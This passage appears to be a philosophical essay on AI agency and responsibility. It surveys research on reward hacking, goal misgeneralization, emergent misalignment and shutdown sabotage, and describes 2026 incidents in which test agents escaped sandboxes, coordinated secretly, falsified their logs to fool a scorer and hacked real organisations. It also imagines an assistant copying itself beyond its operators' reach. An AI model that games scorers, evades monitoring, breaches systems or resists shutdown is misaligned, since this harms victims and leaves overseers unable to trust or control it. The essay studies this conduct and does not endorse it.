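Exploit rates in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) range from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. But a rate of 0% may not tell us much about other tasks. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested models on 21 text games with planted loopholes. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best at winning without exploiting them, but a model's rate of cheating in one setting did not predict its rate in another. *SpecBench* (2026) tests coding agents on building whole programs. The agent can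 see one set of tests, while the researchers hold back another that represents what they want. An agent that passes the visible tests but fails the hidden ones has met the objective without building the program the researchers wanted.

A defender of the extension view can reply that people chose the score, so a system that exploits it is carrying out a badly worded instruction. This is a good reason to hold the developers responsible, but a much weaker reason to say that the cheating expressed what they wanted. If a manager pays call-centre staff for each call they finish, and they start hanging up on customers, she should have seen it coming, but that doesn't mean hanging up was her purpose.

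### The coin and the right-hand wall

A system can learn the wrong goal even when its developers reward exactly what they want. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) showed this with CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. Getting the coin, which is what the researchers wanted, earned a reward of 10, and nothing else earned anything. The coin was at the far right in every training level, but the researchers put it somewhere else in the test levels.

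Here is what a successful run earns under each of two goals that the system might have learned:

| What the system pursues | Training: coin at the right-hand end | Test: coin somewhere off the system's path |
|---|---|---|
| The coin | 10 | 10 |
| The right-hand end of the level | 10 | 0 |

The training algorithm uses only the first column of scores. More practice on levels of the same kind wouldn't help, because both goals get the same score on every one of them.

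When the coin moved, the trained system generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and measured how often this happened. After training on 100,000 levels, their system got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels, compared with 55.50% for a simple program that kept moving or jumping to the right. Armstrong and colleagues think the small difference may only reflect the trained system's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the trained system jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin in view behind it.

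Although the coin had always been next to a wall, "move right" predicts the system's behaviour better than "find the wall" does. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall passable, the system reached it 114 times and kept going through it every time.

There are fixes for CoinRun. Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels made the system much more likely to go for it. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), it was enough to scatter the coins over the rightmost 20% of each training level, after which the system could find them anywhere. Armstrong and colleagues had their system produce two guesses about what the reward was for. Once it knew which guess was right, which a person could tell it by choosing between two pictures, it got the coin in 71.70% of levels. (Their company, Aligned AI, owns the method.)

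But people can use such a fix only if they suspect that the two goals might differ, or at least recognise the right one when they see it. In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, a system learned to find a yellow line in a maze. When the researchers then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it picked the gem 89% of the time. If the designers cared about lines, it had learned the wrong goal. But they might never have asked themselves whether colour or shape mattered, in which case they had no intended goal on that question for the system to learn.

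Langosco and colleagues expect systems to pick up a substitute goal when it is simpler than the intended one or gives more frequent feedback. They compare this with evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants but produced people who care more about food and love.

CoinRun is a counterexample to Popa's claim that a system's own goals are always means to its designers' goal. Going right was a good way to get the coin in training, but it stops being a means to that goal when the coin is behind the character. Popa can still rightly say that the coin is what makes this behaviour a failure. But to predict where the character will go next, you need to know that it heads for the right-hand end of the level, which no one chose as a goal. The example shows that a system trained on a human-designed objective won't necessarily pursue a goal that a human chose, though a small game can't show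 how often this happens in large language models.

### Subgoals that serve almost any task

A system can also acquire unwanted aims while pursuing exactly the goal someone gave it. Whether its task is to book a class or to prove a theorem, it can't finish if somebody switches it off, and it will usually do better with more computing power, money or access. Philosophers call this idea the instrumental convergence thesis. Dung, following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, explains that some subgoals, including self-preservation and gaining resources and power, are useful for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. A capable planner would therefore have some reason to resist shutdown even if it didn't value its own survival.

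A subgoal of this kind fits Popa's account better than CoinRun does, because it is a means to what a person asked for. Alice's assistant broke into the server to get her into the class. But a means to someone's goal can still be something she has forbidden. If a system picks up a subgoal because it is useful for almost any task, we can't infer much from Alice's request about which limits the system might cross.

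A useful subgoal can also become a goal the system pursues for its own sake. Langosco and colleagues trained a system on another game, in which it earned a reward for each chest it opened and each chest used up a key. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training, so looking for keys was a good strategy. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the system went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to collect the pictures in the corner of the screen that showed the keys it already had.

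The evidence about language models is harder to interpret. *Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026) discusses an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which some models sabotaged their shutdown mechanism, even when the prompt told them to allow the shutdown. Schlatter and colleagues described this as self-preservation. Rajamanoharan and Nanda investigated and found that much of the behaviour came from ambiguous instructions and from incentives to complete the task.

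If the instructions were ambiguous, the model may have been following one human instruction over another, which is hardly a goal of its own. If it sabotaged the shutdown because it had an incentive to complete the task, it behaved as the instrumental convergence thesis leads us to expect. This second explanation counts against the idea that the model wanted to survive, but the sabotage is just as much of a problem for whoever is trying to switch the model off.

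### Narrow training, broad effects

The CoinRun system learned something close to the intended goal, but language models sometimes learn things that seem unrelated to their training task. Betley and colleagues found the best-known case in 2025, when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with insecure code and no warning about its flaws. Afterwards, the model sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice when people asked about things unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), the rate of such answers was 20% on eight questions Betley and colleagues had selected and 6% on 48 they had fixed in advance.

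The researchers also ran a comparison in which the user asked for the same flawed code for teaching purposes, such as a computer security course. The broad misbehaviour then largely disappeared. Whether the user had wanted the flawed code therefore seemed to matter more than the code itself.

Wang and colleagues found the same effect with bad advice. They fine-tuned some copies of GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and others on correct answers to similar questions. Only the models trained on wrong answers became broadly misaligned. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

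Reinforcement learning had a similar effect on o3-mini when a grader rewarded wrong answers. A reward is a single number, so it carries far less information than a written example of how to behave badly. Because so little information was enough to cause the misbehaviour, Wang and colleagues suggest the model may already have contained whatever produced it.

They looked for this hidden ingredient with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features. One feature, which they named the "toxic persona", was most active on text such as quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and suppressing it made the misaligned models misbehave less. They suggest that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character in pre-training, and that training on bad answers then strengthens the characters who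 would give them, along with those characters' other bad habits.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for the source of these persona features in four open models. They searched a million web documents from a pre-training collection and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. This complicates Noller's point about training data. A novelist who writes a murderer's speech has a purpose, perhaps to make readers dislike murderers. If that speech helps a model behave like a villain, the behaviour has a human source, but it doesn't carry out the novelist's purpose and needn't carry out the developer's either.

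The persona explanation isn't settled. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* describes a rival account, in which the broad change is a side effect because some adjustments that help with the narrow task also affect unrelated behaviour. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that the evidence for each account comes from a different combination of data and models, which makes the accounts hard to test against each other.

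These researchers set out to make models misbehave, so their success may be unsurprising. Reward hacking is a more realistic test because it can arise by accident in ordinary training. Wang and colleagues' cheating models scored 0% on the study's main test of broad misalignment. But they were more likely than honest versions to confidently answer questions that required tools they didn't have, and to remove safety checks when doing so would help with a task.

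MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported a broader effect in November 2025. According to Eshuijs and colleagues, they found that models that learned to hack rewards in Anthropic's production training environments became misaligned both on safety tests and in realistic tasks where they acted as agents. It isn't clear why this effect was broader than the one at OpenAI. Outsiders will find it hard to check because, as Eshuijs and colleagues point out, such studies use closed models and disclose little about how the training worked.

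One of Anthropic's remedies is to tell the model during training that reward hacking is allowed, a technique called inoculation prompting. A model that cheats with permission is less likely to learn to behave badly in general, so permission seems to matter here much as it does in agency law.

However, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that permission could hide the misbehaviour instead of removing it. Models trained with such a statement looked fine on ordinary questions but misbehaved when the prompt contained a similar statement, sometimes even one with the opposite meaning. The original security-course comparison was also less reassuring than it had seemed, because GPT-4.1 models trained on that data misbehaved when a new prompt resembled the training requests, for instance by stating that the task was educational.

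Diluting the bad data had the same weakness. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish recipes containing poison. The model gave no misaligned answers to "How do I make a quick buck?", but 4.3% of its answers were misaligned when they added "in the maritime industry". After training on a mix of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless conversation, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on ordinary questions and 22.3% of the time when instructed to format its answers like code.

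This matters a lot for the control condition, because someone may be able to change a system without anyone knowing that it still needs changing. Wang and colleagues had found that a few hundred good examples were enough to bring a misaligned GPT-4o back to normal on their tests. But Dubiński and colleagues could still bring out the misbehaviour with code-like prompts after as many as 10,000 good examples. A company might therefore retrain its model, see it pass every standard test, and sell it in good faith without having corrected the problem.

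### Real goals or apparent ones

Dung applies Dennett's standard, by which a system has a goal if attributing that goal to it is useful, for instance in predicting what it does. This is usually the case when the system aims at the same state in many situations and gets back on course after a disturbance. By this standard, the CoinRun system has the goal of going right, and a chess program has goals like capturing its opponent's queen. Many philosophers would object to saying that a program in a video game "wants" to go right, but Dennett's standard is more modest and doesn't require that claim.

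Langosco and colleagues turned a similar idea into a calculation. They take the path a system follows and compare two explanations of it: that the system is an agent pursuing some goal, or that it is a "device" that just responds to each situation in some fixed way. The probability of the path on the agent explanation is

p(path | agent) = Σ p(path | goal) × p(goal),

where the sum runs over all the goals the system might have and p(goal) is how likely each one seemed beforehand. The device explanation gets a matching sum over possible devices. If a system does badly in a new setting, but the agent explanation still makes its path more likely on average, then it has kept its skills and is pursuing the wrong goal.

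Langosco and colleagues tested a method for estimating the probability that a system is an agent, using a small grid with a target square. One simulated traveller kept going to where the target used to be, and the method gave a probability above 99.9% that it was an agent. Another had memorised a single route and moved at random when it started somewhere new, and the method gave it about 7%. The method thus distinguishes numerically between pursuing the wrong goal and being lost. Nobody can yet run this test on a language model that breaks into a server. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impossible in large environments, and that it is hard to say in advance how likely each goal is.

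Researchers mostly have to infer a language model's goals from its behaviour in artificial situations, and Gupta and colleagues think researchers often infer too much. The same behaviour could come from a real internal goal, a habit like "finish the task", an ambiguous instruction, or playing a role. Role-playing is a serious problem for tests that put a model in a dramatic scenario. If the prompt reads like the opening of a story about a treacherous machine, the model may simply be continuing the story. Gupta and colleagues cite Summerfield and colleagues, who draw a comparison with research on ape language in the 1970s, when scientists read too much into striking anecdotes.

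Gupta and colleagues also raise doubts about the numbers. Researchers usually have another language model judge which answers are misaligned. When Gupta and colleagues rescored the same answers with different judges and cut-off rules, the rate of misalignment ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also fine-tuned a small Llama model on harmless but unusual data about unpopular aesthetic preferences, and 5.88% of its coherent answers counted as misaligned. We can't subtract that figure from the rates in other studies, which used different models and judges. But it suggests that some of what researchers call emergent misalignment may come from unusual training data in general, rather than from anything like a villainous character.

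People worried about these risks reply that waiting for conclusive evidence can be dangerous when the possible harm is enormous. Gupta and colleagues largely accept this. They think that, even without proof of what the model intended, evidence about behaviour can justify monitoring and further investigation, and evidence of consistent harmful effects in realistic settings makes a stronger case for regulation. They object only to presenting such evidence as proof of a hidden goal. That proof would require experiments that change something inside the model or its training and rule out other explanations. The steering experiments on the toxic persona partly meet this standard, but they identify a feature that influences behaviour, which falls short of identifying a goal.

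If an agent deletes a hospital's records because it was playing a villain, the records are still gone, but the reason for the deletion affects what would prevent another. Clearer instructions would help if the agent had misread an ambiguous one. They might do very little if it had learned to finish its task whatever anyone told it.

Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, avoid the dispute about inner goals by treating agency as a matter of degree. A system has more agency the less people specify how it should do a task, the more directly it affects the world, the more it acts "as if" it were trained for a particular objective, and the further ahead it plans. They use the word partly to challenge Johnson and Verdicchio's claim that designers control how their systems behave. They also insist that calling a system an agent takes no responsibility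 away from people, just as employers who hire carelessly are liable when an employee does harm.

The purpose condition can also be applied without deciding whether a machine has inner goals, because an output can fail it even if the machine has none. But the explanations that Gupta and colleagues offer as alternatives to a real goal still matter, because under some of them the output comes from a person's purpose and under others it doesn't. When a user asks for a villain's monologue, the villainy is part of what the user wanted. A villain's answer to a question about what to do on a boring fishing trip may still be role-play, but nobody asked the system to play a role.

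## What the unauthorised actions of AI agents in 2026 show

In 2026, agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing broke into other people's computers, though nobody at either company had wanted them to. These break-ins show that AI systems also act against people's wishes in real organisations. A defender of the extension view could fairly have questioned this before, because the earlier evidence comes from games and experiments, and researchers designed some of those experiments to make models misbehave.

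The largest case began with ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can exploit security flaws. Each task gives an agent a piece of software and names one flaw in it. The agent has to use that flaw to get hold of a hidden string of data, called a flag, which proves that it got in. OpenAI ran the test in July in an environment that it meant to seal off from the internet. The agents got out, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report about this in August. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, give a separate account, which they put together after six days at OpenAI's offices. (Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.)

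The news led Anthropic to check 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that its Claude models had got into the real systems of three organisations during a similar exercise, in which the model attacks a made-up company to find a flag.

The third case most resembles Alice's, because the task had nothing to do with hacking. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that in June an OpenAI agent got into non-public files on a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent was looking up public spending on medicine for an internal test.

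| | Hugging Face | Anthropic's three organisations | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task people set | Break into test software through one named flaw | Attack a fictional company and find a flag | Research public spending on medicine |
| What the agents did beyond it | Reached the internet, organised among themselves and broke into a real company | Broke into real systems; one model published harmful software | Got into the portal and read non-public statistics and program files |
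| What people decided or left undone | Switched off the usual safeguards; let testing go on after an alert in June | Left internet access open while telling the models there was none; did not watch the runs live | Ran the agent without the usual safeguards; took about a month to report the breach after finding it |
| Who accepted responsibility, and how | OpenAI: "some early signals" could have "triggered an earlier response" | Anthropic: making fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone" | OpenAI's chief strategy officer: "We should have handled our responsibilities better" |
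| What changed | OpenAI shut down the main model, restricted network access and expanded monitoring | Anthropic stopped its cyber tests, then promised continuous monitoring and stricter checks on suppliers | OpenAI promised immediate notification; Australia set up a taskforce |

### What the agents did and what they knew

OpenAI ran tens of thousands of ExploitGym agents at once and meant each to work alone. Many had an impossible task because the flaw they had to use didn't lead to the flag. OpenAI says no model has ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Some of the stuck agents discovered they could leave each other messages in a shared storage system, and 93% of the tasks they discussed there were among those 198. Wijk and colleagues count roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

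Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without using the named flaw. But their instructions said that any other method would fail, and they believed that a scoring program would check this by reading the record of their work. So they looked for ways to fool it. Wijk and colleagues think that the attack grew out of this effort and that the agents mainly hoped to find clues at Hugging Face about how the scoring program worked. OpenAI says the motive was to find solutions to the tasks.

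The evidence leaves room for both accounts. Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack, label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. It labelled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' past attempts. It judged the scorer to be the main motive for about 60% and solutions or past attempts for about 30%. The researchers didn't have time to check these labels carefully. They noticed that the model often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

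The agents' reasoning, which Wijk and colleagues later read, is hard to reconcile with Fortune's (2026) claim in July that the AI "didn't know it was hacking". One agent wrote that the user "only authorizes target server, not HF infra". Another noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few agents held back. One called the activity malicious and did not take part. Another vetoed a plan to email a researcher and ask for access because it considered this manipulating a person, although it had probably taken part in the hacking. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did.

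Anthropic's models had much better reason to be confused. Their prompt told them that they were in a simulation without internet access. This was false, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that supplied the test environment. The three models then behaved differently:

- Claude Opus 4.7 was attacking a fictional company that shared its name with a real website. It broke into the real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the system was real, and it never stopped for that reason.
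- Claude Mythos 5 put booby-trapped software on a public site, where 15 real systems downloaded and ran it in about an hour. It had noted early on that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026.
- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. When it worked out that the target was real, it stopped.

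The Medicare agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another public body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that it then turned to the Medicare portal, where it read parts of internal program files and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

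### What people could have stopped

OpenAI had several chances to prevent the attack on Hugging Face. In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run, and the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it. A week later the agents' activity knocked out the shared storage system. OpenAI rebuilt it, closed some of the routes the agents had used, and resumed cyber tests on 7 July. When the tests resumed, the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't understand how much the agents were communicating, and by the next day the agents had a new message board.

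OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed an intrusion, and connected the two the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from the technical report that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring of models' reasoning it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

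The case therefore meets the control condition if the condition requires only that somebody could have stopped the agents beforehand. The staff on call in June had an alert and a cause, and they could have ended the run. The case fails the stricter version, which requires somebody to be following the agents as they act, because nobody was doing so on 11 July, when hundreds of them turned to Hugging Face.

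The agents' actions also create a problem for Nyholm's supervised-collaborator version of the extension view, in which machines defer to people. Many of these agents did defer, but to each other. One agent sent out hundreds of assignments, and Wijk and colleagues found that 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received work that originated with it. Another agent, when it first promised to run a risky experiment, reasoned that "We should obey collective." Deference makes a machine a person's junior partner only if the authority it defers to is a person or takes orders from one.

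The agents also interfered with the evidence that a supervisor would rely on. They developed ways to make the record show one command while the system ran another, and Wijk and colleagues found such changes in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those they examined. All the cases they found were small tests. The agents' stated aim was to fool the automatic scorer, and there was very little sign that they were trying to deceive people, but a person who read the false record would still be misled.

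Both companies had deliberately switched off their usual safeguards, because a filter that blocks a model's actions makes it hard to test what the model can do. That is a good reason, but it makes containing the test much more important. Anthropic says that it and Irregular could have checked every route to the internet before the tests began and monitored the logs while they ran. Its earliest incident dates from April, and it found all three in July. The two victims it had contacted by then hadn't noticed anything.

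Nobody noticed the Medicare breach for almost two months either. OpenAI had documented it by 12 August, after reviewing past runs. The Australian government's systems did not detect it, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese wanted the investigation to find out why.

### Who answered for it

Neither company tried to blame the software, but both were careful about what responsibility they accepted. In its technical report, OpenAI calls the models' actions "unintended" and a by-product of their attempts to solve the test. It admits that early signals could have led to a faster response, but its qualification, "with the benefit of hindsight", is generous to the people who saw the alert in June.

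Anthropic's phrase "as if the responsibility were ours alone" is about making repairs. The words "as if" leave open how much blame belongs to its partner, Irregular, and Anthropic says in the same post that Irregular could have done more. This is accountability in Nissenbaum's sense, but it doesn't settle who was at fault or who should pay.

OpenAI went further in Australia, where its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, began his appearance at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October with an apology. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) quotes him as saying "We are sorry", and KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* quotes him as saying that the breach "should not have happened". But he apologised mostly for the delay in disclosing it. OpenAI had waited until 10 September to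 tell anyone in Australia, and then wrote to a public inbox. Kwon said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed Australia might never have discovered the breach without that email.

The delay and the breach are both attributable to OpenAI, but in different ways. People at the company decided to wait and could state their reason, so the delay was their own act. No one decided to enter the portal. OpenAI's statement about the breach, quoted by ITPro, was that "our models took actions we did not intend". The company accepts that the models are its own but says it did not intend what they did, which is a coherent position but differs from the extension view.

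Hugging Face seems to have drawn a similar distinction. It reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was behind it. After OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said that "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI was still responsible for the attack, even without malicious intent.

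Nearly 100 pages of emails and messages, released by the Australian government on 23 November, show that the government caused part of the delay. Information Age reports that OpenAI's email went unseen for almost 36 hours and took another week to reach the Prime Minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator. The government has ordered a rapid review as well as the taskforce, and the breach has strengthened its case for a law on AI safety. In October it was still considering whether the breach had broken existing law, which may depend on whether the law requires someone to have intended the access.

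OpenAI told the October hearing that it now monitors models in real time during training and notifies victims before it has all the facts. It had already warned more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents in which its agents did things people hadn't intended. The new practice seems to be partly working. An agent still hacked the New South Wales government shortly before the hearing, but OpenAI reported it within 48 hours, according to KBC, which is a great improvement on the Medicare case.

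What changed at Anthropic is less clear. *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), a machine-written entry in an OECD incident database, lists a temporary halt in training, tighter security and organisational changes.

### Did the agents carry out anyone's purpose?

A defender of the extension view can say that the agents were chasing a score that people had built. On this reading, the attack on Hugging Face came from a badly specified human purpose, and the agents resemble call-centre staff who hang up on customers because their manager pays them by the call.

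OpenAI's review of its training supports this reading. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and earned a reward. This kind of cheating became more common over the training runs that led to the main model, and in one of those runs agents also probed systems outside the task more often. Even the message board has an indirect human source. OpenAI had trained its models to work together through an official tool, and it believes the improvised channels grew out of that training.

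The agents believed that a program would read their records and catch them cheating. They had got the idea from a published paper about the test, but no such program existed, so they were chasing a different score from the one OpenAI had built. Wijk and colleagues believe that an agent could have earned a perfect score just by handing in the flag it had worked out, which the agents knew how to do more than a day before any of them found a way into Hugging Face. A defender of the view that AI decisions extend human action can reply that the agents were still trying to score well and had their facts wrong, like an employee who works all weekend for a bonus that the firm doesn't offer. That's fair, but we can't explain the attack by looking only at what people built, because we also need the agents' mistaken beliefs about it.

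Some agents also gave up their own chance of passing. Coordinators recruited agents to run experiments that would probably ruin their own task but might tell the others something about the scorer. One reluctant agent decided that "continuity and fairness says go". Many of the volunteers thought they had already spoiled their chances, so they may have felt they had little to lose, but at least one that agreed had a very large budget left. Training in teamwork may explain this willingness, but that doesn't mean anyone at OpenAI had set the goal of helping a crowd of strangers cheat.

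The other reading is that the purpose condition failed, because nobody wanted the attack and the instructions ruled it out. This seems right in the Hugging Face case. In a blog post, OpenAI called the actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". OpenAI ran ExploitGym to find out whether its models could exploit particular flaws. Besides breaking the instructions, the agents pursued the score in a way that would have defeated this purpose, since a pass obtained by tampering with the scorer would not have shown whether they could exploit those flaws.

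Anthropic's case fits the extension view better. Suppose an employer gives a demolition crew the wrong address, and the crew knocks down a stranger's house. The employer didn't want that, but the crew was doing the job it was given, and the obvious explanation is the employer's mistake. Similarly, Anthropic had told its models to attack, set no limits on where they could look for the flag, and told them they couldn't reach the internet. Anthropic says it saw no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own, and calls the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure.

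The comparison works best for the research model, which stopped when it realised that it was in a real system. It works badly for Opus 4.7, which kept going after finding signs that the system was real. Anthropic says models that recognised a real system and continued assumed it was part of the challenge. But its description mentions this reasoning in only two of the four Opus runs, leaving the other two unexplained.

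The Medicare breach falls between these cases. The agent was looking for figures on medical spending, as OpenAI had asked, and got some of them by a route that OpenAI says it didn't intend. It is unclear whether OpenAI had told it to stay out of private systems. This probably matters less than it seems to, because a research assistant sent to look up statistics doesn't need to be told not to break into the archive. OpenAI had asked for the search but would hardly have endorsed the break-in, so the case only partly meets the purpose condition, as Alice's did.

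It is still uncertain what in the training produced this behaviour. The investigation by Wijk and colleagues did not examine that question, and they couldn't run the main model because OpenAI had restricted access to it. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full inquiry should try to trace such behaviour to particular training runs and ask whether the developer's fixes address the cause. OpenAI has shown that it rewarded similar conduct and that the conduct became more common. This makes training a likely cause but doesn't show how much of the attack it explains.

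After the incident, OpenAI tested how often a model would break into infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model had the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT. These are the company's own tests, and outsiders would need to repeat them. If the results hold up, they suggest that the agents had no fixed determination to cheat, despite appearances. They also suggest that the people who chose a bare set of instructions for the test greatly influenced what happened, although they neither wanted nor foresaw an attack on Hugging Face.

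## Whether the view survives when goals come apart

People at OpenAI helped to bring about the attack on Hugging Face, but none of them had it as a goal, and nobody stopped it. A critic of the extension view can turn cases like this into a general objection:

1. An output is part of a person's action only if it serves that person's purposes or stays under that person's control.
2. Some AI systems depart from the goals people set for them, and their outputs may then do neither.
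3. So some outputs of AI systems are not part of anyone's action.

The opening premise requires either purpose or control, which seems right. A woman who posts a letter bomb can't call it back, but the explosion is still something she did, because that was her purpose in sending it. Whether control is enough without purpose is less clear. A father who hears his son drumming at 3 a.m. and could stop him with a word may be to blame for staying in bed, but the drumming isn't something he does. So the premise favors the extension view by not ruling out cases in which the person only let something happen.

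### Four degrees of disconnection

How far a system departs from the goals people set for it is a matter of degree. Four versions of Alice's story show the range:

- In the original story, the assistant uses a forbidden means to a goal that Alice set. It breaks into a server to get her into the class.
- In another version, it has learned a different goal from the intended one. Company Y trained it by rewarding it whenever a confirmation email arrived, and it learned to pursue confirmations. The class Alice wants has a waiting list, so the assistant books her into a half-empty class in another town, which confirms in seconds.
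- The assistant might also revise its final goal, the one it pursues for its own sake. It starts out trying to get Alice what she asks for, reads a great deal about health along the way, and concludes that places should go to the people who need exercise most. It gives hers to a stranger with diabetes.
- Or perhaps nobody can stop or change it. It has copied itself to rented servers that Company Y can't find, and it pays the rent by reselling places in popular classes. It still signs Alice up every week, two years after she moved abroad.

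The 2026 break-ins are real cases of agents using forbidden means, and CoinRun is a clear but small case of a system learning the wrong goal. The other two versions are more speculative. None of the agents in the 2026 incidents clearly revised its final goal, and the companies could still shut them down.

Losing control of a system is also different from the system having a strange goal. If Alice had stayed in town, the assistant on the hidden servers would have kept doing exactly what she had asked.

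### Tracking and tracing

Many governments and campaigners agree that people should keep "meaningful human control" over weapons that pick their own targets, but they have had trouble saying what that means. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven offer an account in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), and also apply it to self-driving cars. They start from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory that people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. If someone with severe agoraphobia sees that he ought to go out and help a person in the street but can't make himself do it, the process behind his behaviour doesn't respond to reasons well enough. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons perfectly well, but the process isn't their own because those reasons are somebody else's.

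Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an autonomous system as part of the process through which people act. One of the two conditions they set for it, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant human moral reasons and the facts that bear on them. If those reasons or facts had been different, its behaviour should have been different too. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, compare this to a thermometer, whose mercury responds to the temperature but not the humidity.

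The idea comes from Robert Nozick's account of knowledge. Suppose you watch Federer reach match point against Nadal in a Wimbledon final, switch off the television and conclude he has won. But rain had stopped play, and the broadcaster was showing last year's final between the same two players. When play resumed, Federer did win. Your belief was true and you had good grounds for it, but you didn't know he had won, because you would have believed it even if he had lost.

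A machine can get things right in the same accidental way. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies without a mistake. It relied on detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

This makes tracking harder to satisfy than the purpose condition. The assistant that pursues confirmations may have booked the right class for Alice forty times. Each booking served her purpose, but the assistant wasn't tracking her reasons, because it would have booked the same classes even if she had wanted something else, as long as those classes confirmed fastest.

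*Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* explains that tracking concerns how closely a system's behaviour follows the reasons of the people who control it. This is also different from whether they can switch the system off. The paper adds that engineers have traditionally looked more at the causal link between controller and machine.

A system can track people's reasons without behaving well. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine a commander who knows that a weapon can't comply with the laws of war and uses it for an unlawful attack. The weapon is under her control because it responds to her reasons, even though they are bad. The relevant reasons can also come from people other than the user. A self-driving car, for example, should follow the traffic laws even if its passenger would like to speed. So the break-in fails the tracking condition twice, because the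 assistant went against both Alice's reasons for wanting it to ask first and lawmakers' reasons for banning hacking.

Tracing requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system be in a position to understand what it can do and that others may rightly hold them to account for its effects. That person needn't be in control when the harm happens. A drunk driver may be incapable of steering by the time he crashes, but his responsibility traces back to his decision to drink when he knew he would be driving. If someone had secretly drugged him, responsibility would trace back to that person instead.

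One person has to have both kinds of understanding. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a responsibility gap that opens when programmers know a weapon's limits but expect the commanders to answer for it, while the commanders accept this responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Something similar could easily happen to Alice. Company Y's engineers might know that the assistant sometimes fails to ask permission, but think the terms of use make this the customer's problem. Alice might know she accepted the terms, but trust the assistant to ask.

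The table applies all four conditions to each of the four versions of the story. "Control" here means that somebody can still stop or change the assistant.

| What the assistant does | Purpose | Control | Tracking | Tracing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
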